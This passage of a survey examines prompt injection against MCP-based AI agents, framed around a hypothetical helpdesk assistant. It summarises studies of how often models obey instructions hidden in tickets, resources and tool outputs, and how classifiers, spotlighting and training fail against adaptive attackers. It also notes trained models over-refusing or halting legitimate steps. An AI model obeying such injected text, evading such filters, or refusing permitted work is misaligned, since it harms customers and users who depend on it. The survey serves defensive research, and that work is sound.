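"Vulnerable" here means that an outsider's text can reach the model in a form that could work as an instruction. The researchers didn't require a model to obey it. They also didn't show that the other 82 tools were safe, because they couldn't test some of them ethically or without special access. The program's false-alarm rate is therefore unknown. When they read the source code, they rejected 35 of the 143 attack scenarios the program had predicted, usually because the tool happened to cut the outside text down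 to something like an ID or a status code. Deliberate protection was rare. Of the 143 tools, 132 passed on outside text without any filtering, and only six filtered it effectively.

More than half of these 177 tools were vulnerable, whereas only 4% of the tools in the census brought in outside text. The two results are compatible because the studies used different samples and criteria. Zhang and colleagues chose popular servers that all read outside data, and they counted any reply that could contain a stranger's words. The census covered every kind of server and counted tools that fetch outside text.

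### How often did 2025 models obey?

Zhao, Hou and colleagues also built ten combinations of popular tools and attacked each one ten times. They placed an instruction in outside content, such as a web page or an email, and then made an ordinary request in Cursor, which chose the model automatically. Nine combinations leaked private data at least once, and three leaked it in six to eight of the ten attempts. The first figure is a generous measure of success, because one leak in ten attempts counts the same as eight.

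With the one combination of tools that never leaked data, an attack would have required the model to fetch a web page, look up work plans and publish the name of a music collection. The researchers concluded that a model is harder to steer into using largely unrelated tools together. The helpdesk assistant lacks this protection because its normal work includes looking up customers and sending emails.

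The choice of model made a large difference. The researchers tried one combination (fetch a page, read a file, send an email) in three host applications with three styles of injected text. The attack succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts on DeepSeek-R1 and 35 of 45 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in only one of 45 on GPT-4.1 and none of 45 on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, GPT-4.1 was one of the two models with which Felendler and colleagues got an agent to reverse a database query, so a model that resists obvious theft may still be vulnerable to subtler manipulation.

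### Tests on resources

In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured attacks through resources separately. They wrote the malicious servers themselves, so their results describe malicious servers better than legitimate ones that deliver a stranger's text. They ran each attack 15 times for each combination of model and host, starting a new conversation each time.

One attack gave a malicious resource an attractive description, to see whether the model would choose it. The hosts in the study didn't let models choose resources, so the researchers tested the models separately. Another attack added misleading text to a resource's contents.

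| Model | Chose the malicious resource | Misleading contents succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% in fast-agent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 93.3% in fast-agent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.7% | 100% in Claude Desktop, 13.3% in fast-agent |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.3% | 100% in Claude Desktop |
| o3 | 13.3% | 0% in fast-agent |

On average, attacks through resource descriptions succeeded 66.7% of the time, and attacks through resource contents 67.8%. A third attack hid harmful code in the part of the server that answers resource requests, and it worked every time. The model had little effect on this result, because the code ran as soon as the host requested the resource and no host checked what the server was doing.

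Claude Sonnet 4 was misled every time in Claude Desktop but only twice in 15 attempts in fast-agent, an open-source framework for building hosts. Claude Desktop passes a resource to the model as a text file, while fast-agent puts it into the user's input. Further experiments confirmed that this difference affects how the model interprets the text, so a success rate from one host is a poor guide to the rate in another. One of the paper's examples is a genuine system log with a false note at the end saying that the problems in it have been fixed. Such a note may be more believable inside a file, where it looks like part of the log.

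The researchers also checked whether scanners could catch malicious servers before anyone connected to them. They generated 120 servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack, and ran two scanners:

| Type of malicious server | mcp-scan (Invariant Labs) | AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading resource description | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmful code behind a resource | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
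| Misleading resource contents | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

mcp-scan detected four of the 120 servers, each with a malicious tool description. AI-Infra-Guard did better because it uses a language model to read the server's code. Each of its scans takes about ten minutes and costs about $0.50. Both scanners may have improved since 2025, but neither approach would detect malicious instructions in a ticket on a legitimate server.

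### Does MCP make injection easier?

Prompt injection is older than MCP, so some of these attacks would succeed however the agent reached its tools. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure MCP's own effect on the success rate by giving agents the same tools and injected text in two setups, one using MCP and the other using direct function calls. The experiment had 847 scenarios, five servers and three models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

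| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Attack that spreads from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as "23-41%". These figures are percentage points. The range leaves out the resource attacks, which had the smallest increase. In relative terms, resource attacks succeeded about one and a half times as often over MCP, and attacks between servers about three times as often.

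Maloyan and Namiot attribute the increase to the protocol's design, including the lack of a boundary between servers once their output is in the model's context. This explanation fits the attacks between servers. When one server was malicious, the success rate also rose with the number of servers, from 47.8% with one server to 78.3% with five.

The design explains the resource result less well, because an instruction in a resource can work without a second server. Packaging may explain it better, given how much it mattered in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' results. If so, part of the increase came from the particular MCP setup that Maloyan and Namiot built, and another host might show a smaller increase or none.

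Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures. The paper proposes an extension to MCP that by default asks the user before data passes between servers. In one table, 31.7% of attacks between servers succeed when the user is asked, but in another only 8.7% succeed with the extension, which is the figure for blocking such transfers completely.

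### Rates for 2026 models

Models released in 2026 have much lower attack success rates in their developers' tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI added on 3 August to the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests. Instructions hidden in outside content succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct chat attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the roughly 75-fold gap suggests that a model's resistance to hostile users is weak evidence that it will resist hostile documents.

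The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is very good, but it doesn't prove immunity, because a model that failed in 2% of such scenarios would still have about a 7% chance of getting through all 129 without a failure.

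Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection in its system card of 1 September 2026. All these results predate the company's November system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are risky to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings with an attacking program that changes its approach in response to the model, and then had outside testers try to break the model for a week. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in one setting, connections to outside services, using attacks it already knew. Familiar attacks could easily have a low success rate even against a weaker model.

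Newer models aren't always more resistant. On OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, which corresponds to a rise in successful attacks from about 0.2% to 3.7%. Opus 4.8 was also less resistant than Opus 4.7 in coding. A company that upgrades its model should therefore repeat its own tests.

### How small rates add up

Anyone can send the helpdesk a hundred tickets at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

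1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the outcome of one attempt doesn't change the chances of the others, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 3.77% would give an attacker a 32% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 98% chance in a hundred. To keep the chance below 5% over a hundred attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, and measurements on an older model show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for strong attacks on that 2025 model:

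| Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% (starting value) | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred, probably because the 4.7% is an average. Some attacks probably work often and others almost never, so a helpdesk ticket that the model has ignored fifty times will probably fail the next time too. The formula gives an upper limit for an attacker who only repeats the same attempts, but one who learns from each failure and rewrites the ticket could do better.

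The setting can affect the success rate more than the number of attempts does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

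An attacker can also get repeated attempts from a single piece of text in a resource. If the host automatically loads a poisoned customer profile whenever an employee opens the case, each opening is another attempt, with a different question from the employee and different surrounding text.

### What the tests leave out

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks, but a determined attacker adapts. OpenAI compared human testers with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on a set of indirect-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%, so human testing alone would have made the model look far safer. Another weakness of fixed attacks is that developers can train a model to recognize them. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, for example, describes a test that placed known attacks in tool output.

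The MCP studies provide little evidence about long tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues started every attempt in a new conversation. Zhang and colleagues examined each tool on its own and excluded attacks that pass through several servers or build up over a conversation. An agent that works through a support inbox for hours might read an instruction early on and act on it much later, when a suitable tool becomes available. These studies can't show whether such a delay makes an attack more or less likely to succeed.

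Resources are also underrepresented. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that every client supported tools but some, including Cursor at the time, didn't support resources, so attacks concentrated on tools. The separate rates for resources above come from Zhao, Liu and colleagues and from Maloyan and Namiot, who all tested models from 2025 or earlier. None of the figures above for 2026 models is specific to resources.

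Tests can exaggerate the danger as well. Researchers give the model hostile text in every trial, while most real tickets are harmless. They may also let the agent act without approval, although an attentive employee would have refused some of its requests.

### How often do real users come to harm?

None of these censuses and experiments counted real victims. The closest evidence is Tenet's test with fake Sentry error reports, which reached working developers' machines but doesn't show how often criminals try such an attack.

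The laboratory rates measure only how often the model obeys hostile text. To estimate real harm, a company would also need to know how much hostile text reaches its agents and how often obeying it causes damage.

Suppose the helpdesk receives 100,000 tickets a month and its model follows 3.77% of injected instructions. The company should expect a successful injection every two or three months if one ticket in 10,000 is hostile, and about 38 a month if one in 100 is. The share of hostile tickets is unknown, and the hundredfold difference between these two estimates is far larger than the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Some successful injections would do no damage, for instance because the assistant had no customer record open.

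A company can reduce this uncertainty for its own systems by searching old tickets for text addressed to an AI assistant and checking what the assistant did after reading it. The search would miss some instructions, so the count would be a minimum.

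## Can filters, labels or training stop injected instructions?

A stranger's ticket passes through several programs before it reaches the model. Along the way, defenders can strip hidden text from the ticket, scan it for instructions or mark it as outside material. The model's developer can also train the model to give outside material less authority.

| Defence | Where it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
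| Removing hidden text | In the server or host, before the text enters the context | Some useful content disappears too |
| Classifier | In the host or a gateway, before the text enters the context | False alarms and some delay |
| Origin marks | In the host, as it assembles the context | A slightly longer prompt |
| Training | In the model itself | The model may ignore legitimate guidance |

### Removing text that people can't see

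An attacker can hide text in a support email by placing it off the screen or writing it in invisible characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes how a researcher used such characters to get instructions into Microsoft's Copilot.

A sanitiser deletes such text before the host passes the email on. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) found that cleaning up the code and unusual characters in web pages made models follow hidden instructions less often. How much this helped depended on how the system divided and retrieved the pages. Cleaning could also make a search miss relevant passages.

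It is hard to decide what hidden text a sanitiser should delete. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found 130 that were invisible. Other programs may display some of those 130, so a list made for one program may not suit another. Deleting invisible characters can also damage legitimate text, because Persian spelling relies on one and many emoji rely on another. Image descriptions for blind readers don't normally appear on the page, so a sanitiser that removed all hidden text would delete them too.

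Sanitising does not stop instructions written in visible text. It could have stopped the Slack demonstration that used invisible characters, but not the GitHub or Sentry attacks, which used ordinary text.

### Scanning content with a classifier

An injection classifier is usually a small model that scores each text. If the score passes a threshold, the host drops the text or asks a person to decide. This defence is easy to adopt because an operator can add a classifier without changing the main model.

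Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on the kind of text that agents receive. Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack and no language model, so every output was harmless. Liu then planted known attacks and ran the same calls again.

Classifiers flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless outputs. One, PIGuard, gave its top score to a message that only confirmed a password change. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs. Because a task usually involves several outputs, it would have interrupted 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks.

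To compare detection fairly, Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. The third benchmark here, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code:

| Classifier | Attacks caught in BIPIA | In AgentDojo | In τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

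A company that chose a classifier by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, but PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts, and it misses almost every injection in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs did best on the two agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and the parts of its training data that contain planted instructions. It was trained on structured tool outputs, and many MCP resources are also structured records, so it is more likely to suit the helpdesk than a classifier trained on chat prompts. The helpdesk still needs to test it on its own tickets and records.

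Even among good classifiers, nearly all missed most injections that asked for a harmless but unrelated task, perhaps because these don't look like attacks.

Some harmless texts look a lot like attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that one classifier scored above 0.98 on F1, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms, but flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related texts. They chose these texts to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary tickets should be lower, but a helpdesk whose customers report phishing emails would receive a fair number of similar messages.

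A larger general-purpose model can act as the classifier instead, but its results depend heavily on how the operator words the prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one such model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections across different prompts. With the prompt that led it to catch 93%, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

Classifiers also have to cover all the text that reaches the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP clients and found that five did no static checking of server-supplied tool descriptions. A host that scans ticket bodies but not names and descriptions has a similar gap.

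### What the error rates mean over 10,000 reads

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hostile text that it lets through. Suppose the helpdesk reads 10,000 resources in a month, of which 10 are hostile. That number is an assumption. The error rates below come from Liu's AgentDojo tests:

| Classifier and setting | Assumed rates | Hostile texts caught | Hostile texts missed | False alarms |
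|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs, strict threshold | Catches 82.2%, flags 1% of harmless texts | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| PIGuard, strict threshold | Catches 2.1%, flags 1% of harmless texts | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| PIGuard, default threshold | Catches 73.1%, flags 20% of harmless texts | 7 | 3 | 1,998 |

Even with the best classifier, only about one alarm in 13 is real, because harmless texts outnumber hostile ones by almost a thousand to one. An employee who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. If 100 of the 10,000 texts were hostile, the same classifier would catch 82 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms would be real.

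False positives interrupt a larger share of harmless cases than of harmless reads, because one case can require several reads. If an employee's case needs five reads and errors are independent, a 1% false-positive rate per read interrupts 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of harmless cases.

A missed ticket isn't necessarily a successful attack, since the model may still ignore the instruction.

### An audit of a defence built for MCP

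Published error rates can also depend on how researchers count and what they test. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, showed this by auditing their own system, CASCADE, one decision at a time. CASCADE runs entirely on local hardware and allows a text, blocks it or refers it to a person.

They ran 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them labelled hostile, through three versions. The first used only rules for detecting suspicious patterns. The second had its own rules and also compared each text with a set of reference examples. The third added a review by a local language model, Llama 3, for some of the uncertain cases.

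The results depended on whether a referral to a person counted as a detection:

| Version | Referrals count: hostile caught / harmless flagged | Only blocks count: hostile caught / harmless flagged | Share of all texts referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 61.05% / 6.05% | 61.05% / 6.05% | 0% |
| Rules and comparison | 94.77% / 11.70% | 0.80% / 1.51% | 68.5% |
| With Llama 3 review | 94.77% / 11.70% | 42.28% / 4.73% | 38.6% |

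The middle version catches 94.77% of attacks by sending most of the texts to a person, and it wrongly blocks only 1.51% of harmless texts because it blocks almost nothing. Either figure is accurate but misleading on its own. The Llama 3 review changed neither figure in the first column. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them correct, and took about 2.5 seconds each time it ran.

The origin of the test data mattered as much. About two thirds of the records were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitated part of an agent's conversation. Four wrappers appeared only around hostile texts and the fifth only around harmless ones. A rule that checked only the wrapper would have caught 72.84% of the attacks with no false positives, a better result than that of CASCADE's 93 hand-written patterns.

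Most of the wrapped texts also appeared in the test set without a wrapper, so the auditors could compare the two forms. For the version without Llama 3, the wrapper cut the false-positive rate from 21.15% to 3.21% and raised detection from 86.00% to 97.99%. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, this version caught 85.84% of attacks and flagged 21.13% of harmless texts. These figures are the best guide to how it would perform on new material, but they may be optimistic because the developers had tuned the system on the same collection.

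At that false-positive rate, the helpdesk would have to handle about 2,100 false alarms per 10,000 reads. The 68.5% referral rate is less useful for estimating this because 70% of the test texts were hostile, while almost none of the helpdesk's texts would be.

The audit also found that the system didn't work as its developers had described. The rule for blocking high-scoring texts took effect only during the first 48 requests, while a component that set the thresholds was warming up. In the version without Llama 3, all later blocks came from a check meant for outgoing replies, which the system mistakenly ran on the start of each incoming text. The check reacted to words such as "password", and blocked a question about how to reset a forgotten password. This mistake accounted for all 23 wrongly blocked texts.

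Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş released the texts, the individual decisions and the analysis scripts, so other researchers can recompute the published counts. But not everything behind those decisions can be reconstructed, because the system didn't log the blocking thresholds or the final scores, and the script that added the wrappers is lost. Llama 3 also gave inconsistent verdicts in 23 of the 360 groups of identical texts it reviewed.

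The audit covers only one system, so it doesn't show that layered filters in general do badly. It does give buyers good reason to ask vendors what happens to referred texts and where the test data came from. The wrapper problem also occurs outside CASCADE. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) found that in data from AgentDojo, a fixed marker around injected text accompanied all 352 unsafe actions but only 321 of 868 safe ones, so a detector could score much better by recognizing the marker.

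### Marking content by origin

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, leaves suspicious text in place but labels it as outside material. It has three variants. Delimiting puts markers before and after the text, datamarking puts a special character between its words, and encoding rewrites it in a code such as Base64.

*No More, No Less* (2026) describes a version of delimiting. The host adds a policy to the user's request, telling the model to treat everything between two markers as data and never as a directive. The markers are random and change with each run, so an outsider can't easily fake the end of the marked section. Like other forms of spotlighting, delimiting needs no extra model calls, so it adds little computation.

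Marking still depends on the model following the policy. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this for a formal model of an agent. For any marking that preserves the content, there is a possible model that reacts to marked text exactly as it does to unmarked text, so the agent still leaks. An agent whose model never obeys marked text is secure. The marking is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of model the host has.

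*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on two open models and found little benefit. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 39.5% to 43.9% for Gemma and fell from 11.7% to 11.4% for Nemotron. Gemma also completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks.

Markers helped in Panthi and colleagues' tests with pasted documents, but those tests had no attacker. A host can still use them because they take little effort to add, as long as nobody relies on them to protect customer records.

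### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to follow a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's version puts the system message first, then the application developer, then the user, and finally tool outputs. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it precisely. Let *B* be the set of responses that the higher-ranked instructions still allow, and *C* the set that would satisfy the next role down. The new set of allowed responses is:

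- *B* ∩ *C*, the responses in both sets, if there are any
- *B* unchanged, if there are none

Suppose the company forbids the assistant to reveal one customer's address to another, and a ticket asks for such an address. The two instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the ticket's request. But if a ticket asks the assistant to add a link to its reply, and neither the company nor the employee has mentioned links, there is no conflict, and the rule taken literally allows the link. The ranking can only enforce limits that someone has set, so the helpdesk needs to state its limits in the system prompt.

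Like role markers, the ranking is of little use if the host attaches a ticket to the employee's own message.

To train this behaviour into GPT-5-Mini, the OpenAI team wrote simple tasks that a program could mark as passed or failed. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranked instruction, and kept revising them as GPT-5-Mini improved. GPT-5-Mini received a reward whenever it followed the higher-ranked instruction.

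Training raised the model's score on a fixed internal test of prompt injection from 0.44 to 1.00. The team then paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks like those in the training set, with bounties for success. They broke 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. When a second copy of the model checked each response, the figure fell to 7.1%. The attackers were testing the ranking in general, not poisoned resources, but their results suggest that a perfect score on a fixed test can overstate how well a model resists human attackers.

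After training, GPT-5-Mini did as well as before on science and mathematics, but its score for matching users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The researchers had to include tasks in which refusing counted as failure, because without them the model refused many more harmless requests.

Dhouib and colleagues found a related problem in agents, where trained models sometimes stopped before a legitimate step because the guidance for it came from a tool. In one example, a model was supposed to change a password without help, but it asked the user for a verification code that it could have retrieved itself. A helpdesk assistant with this fault might read the return instructions in a courier's reply and then ask the employee what to do.

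Their own method, RAISED, tries to avoid this. A frozen copy of the model first solves a task without an injection. The researchers then train another copy to give the same responses when the tool output contains one. The model thus learns to act as though the injection weren't there, while still using the legitimate guidance around it. Gemma's results on AgentDojo compare well with those of an earlier training method, SecAlign++:

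| Version of Gemma | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39.5% | 84.5% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% |

Other training runs have left more risk. In *TRACER* (2026), for example, training cut the success rate of attacks in tool outputs from 59.4% to 15.0%. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a model may overlook an instruction, give it the wrong priority, or reason correctly and still give the wrong response. These failures may each call for different training.

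This kind of training is mostly up to model developers. The helpdesk can choose a well-trained model, but it can't retrain a closed one from scratch. RAISED's excellent results also come from tests against attacks that didn't adapt to the defence.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Defences that do well on fixed tests often do much worse against attackers who see what worked and try again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against direct misuse or prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

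| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | Not given here | 71% |

These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a classifier's confidence score. A stranger who emails the helpdesk would have much less information, so the figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

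*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker less help, showing it only whether each attempt succeeded and limiting it to a small budget. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, adapting the attacks still raised their success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%. The adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without any defence, so PIGuard roughly halved their success rate. PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the agents' success on ordinary tasks by between a quarter and a half, which is a large loss in exchange for that protection.

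With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and its details, but 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the outside text. An employee who types "do whatever this ticket asks" therefore takes a much bigger risk than one who types "check whether order 4471 qualifies for a refund".

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern with a different model. Several defences that let through few fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones.

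However, *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a language-model filter that kept its error rates low even when an automated attacker adapted to it. This is better evidence than a fixed test, but the attacker used only one method and the five best attack patterns that method found, so another method might still succeed. Defenders should ask who attacked a product, what feedback the attackers received and how long they had.

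### Are imperfect filters still worth using?

Nasr and colleagues report some of the harshest results, but they still call detectors a "useful—but limited" component of a broader defence because they can stop some unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers won't spend days studying one company's helpdesk, and a filter that stops copied attacks also leaves employees fewer incidents to investigate.

Combining defenses can stop more attacks than using either one alone. Suppose a classifier misses 17.8% of hostile tickets and the model obeys 3.77% of the ones it receives. If these failures were independent, only about 0.7% of hostile tickets would succeed. The real figure is probably higher, because an instruction that looks like ordinary helpdesk work may get past both defenses.

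Adding a safeguard can also make a model less resistant to attack or less able to complete its tasks. On fixed tests, some of the safeguards that the OpenAI team put around their trained model lowered both its resistance and its general performance, although the response checker helped against human attackers. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard 2 cut successful attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also cut the share of tasks Gemma completed under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%. Operators should therefore test the model and its safeguards together, and measure completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

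A filter also cannot make up for an agent with too much power. Gaire and colleagues point out that safety filters cannot detect the later effects of a tool call, so the damage from a missed instruction still depends on the limits on the agent's permissions and outgoing traffic.

The harm from a false alarm depends partly on what the host does next. If the host silently deletes a flagged ticket, a customer may never get a reply. It could instead keep the ticket out of the model's context and ask an employee to read it in the ordinary inbox, which takes a few minutes but still gets the customer an answer.

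## Which limits on the agent contain the damage?

A hostile ticket may get past the helpdesk's filters, and the model may obey it. To limit the damage, Willison quotes a rule from a paper on agent design that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that changes something or sends data out. Ordinary software can enforce much of this rule, whichever model the helpdesk uses.

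### Giving the assistant less access

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. In an MCP system, an operator can apply it to access tokens and servers.

In the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, the agent's credentials covered far more than the task required. MCP's usual setup makes this mistake easy. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that the MCP server holds the credentials, so the database behind it receives only the server's identity, with no information about which agent made a request or why. If the helpdesk's server uses one powerful account for everyone, the database will return any customer's record to any employee's assistant.

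*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends authenticating each user separately and limiting what each user can access. The helpdesk could also tie access to the open case. When an employee opens order 4471, the server would let the assistant read only that customer's record. An injected request for the whole customer list would then fail, however persuasive its wording.

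Servers need limits too. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a Brown University thesis, proposes that developers list what each tool needs, including network addresses, folders and programs. An operator can turn that list into settings for a container, an isolated environment in which the server runs. For example, a tool that only adds numbers needs no network connection or files, so its container should deny both. Developers have to write these lists by hand, and a mistake can allow unneeded access or break the tool.

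Narrow permissions can't prevent misuse of the access that a task needs. A refund assistant, for example, has to read a customer's record and write to customers, and that access is enough to leak data. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

### Separating untrusted text from private data

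An operator can avoid the lethal trifecta by keeping strangers' text and private data in separate sessions. Ntousakis's system, SAMOS, does this with a gateway between the host and its MCP servers. Developers label each tool "high" or "low" according to how confidential its sources and destinations are, and the gateway keeps a label for the whole session.

Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack:

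1. The agent lists the issues in a public repository, and the gateway labels the session low.
2. The planted issue leads the agent to request a private repository, which has a high label.
3. The gateway refuses, because the session already contains public material.

The attack fails before the agent reads anything private. However, the same rule would block a developer who wants the agent to fix a public bug using notes from a private repository. The thesis tests only the GitHub case and doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete. SAMOS also labels tools rather than individual pieces of data, so a tool that reads both public and private repositories must either return a label with each result or be split into two tools.

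A single low-to-high scale suits the helpdesk poorly because a ticket can be both confidential and written by a stranger. If tickets were labelled high, the gateway would detect no conflict when the assistant then read a customer record, but if they were labelled low, it would block every refund that requires both a ticket and a customer record.

The helpdesk can instead split the work between two sessions. In the first, a model with no tools and no customer data reads the ticket and fills in an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. The second session has the customer record and the email tool, but receives only those two fields from the first. The stranger can still get the first model to enter a wrong order number or reason, but can't fit an instruction into either field.

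### Restricting where data can go

An operator can block all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses. The helpdesk's servers might need only the customer database, the order system and the mail server. The operating system or container should enforce the block, so that the block also covers any programs the agent runs.

A list of approved sites doesn't stop leaks through an approved service that can deliver data to strangers. The helpdesk's mail server can send a message to anyone, and the GitHub attack leaked data through GitHub itself. So the check has to cover the recipient as well as the service. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code now checks whether the destination of a code upload or pull request is public, private or trusted. The helpdesk's email tool could accept only the verified address of the customer whose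 case is open. The tool's code would enforce this rule, so nothing in a ticket could change it.

These restrictions need upkeep, as the Agentforce flaw showed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates tools to prevent dangerous actions, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. If the helpdesk changes courier, parcel lookups will fail until someone updates the list.

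### How well do people review an agent's actions?

Hosts often ask the user to approve consequential actions, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but this doesn't easily explain why they refused less often as sessions went on.

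Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published the result when it made that reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. It also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models provided most of the protection. OpenAI's equivalent reviewer made a larger difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model.

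Some users stop reviewing the agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, approval prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. A host therefore shouldn't widen the agent's permissions because of a long run of approvals.

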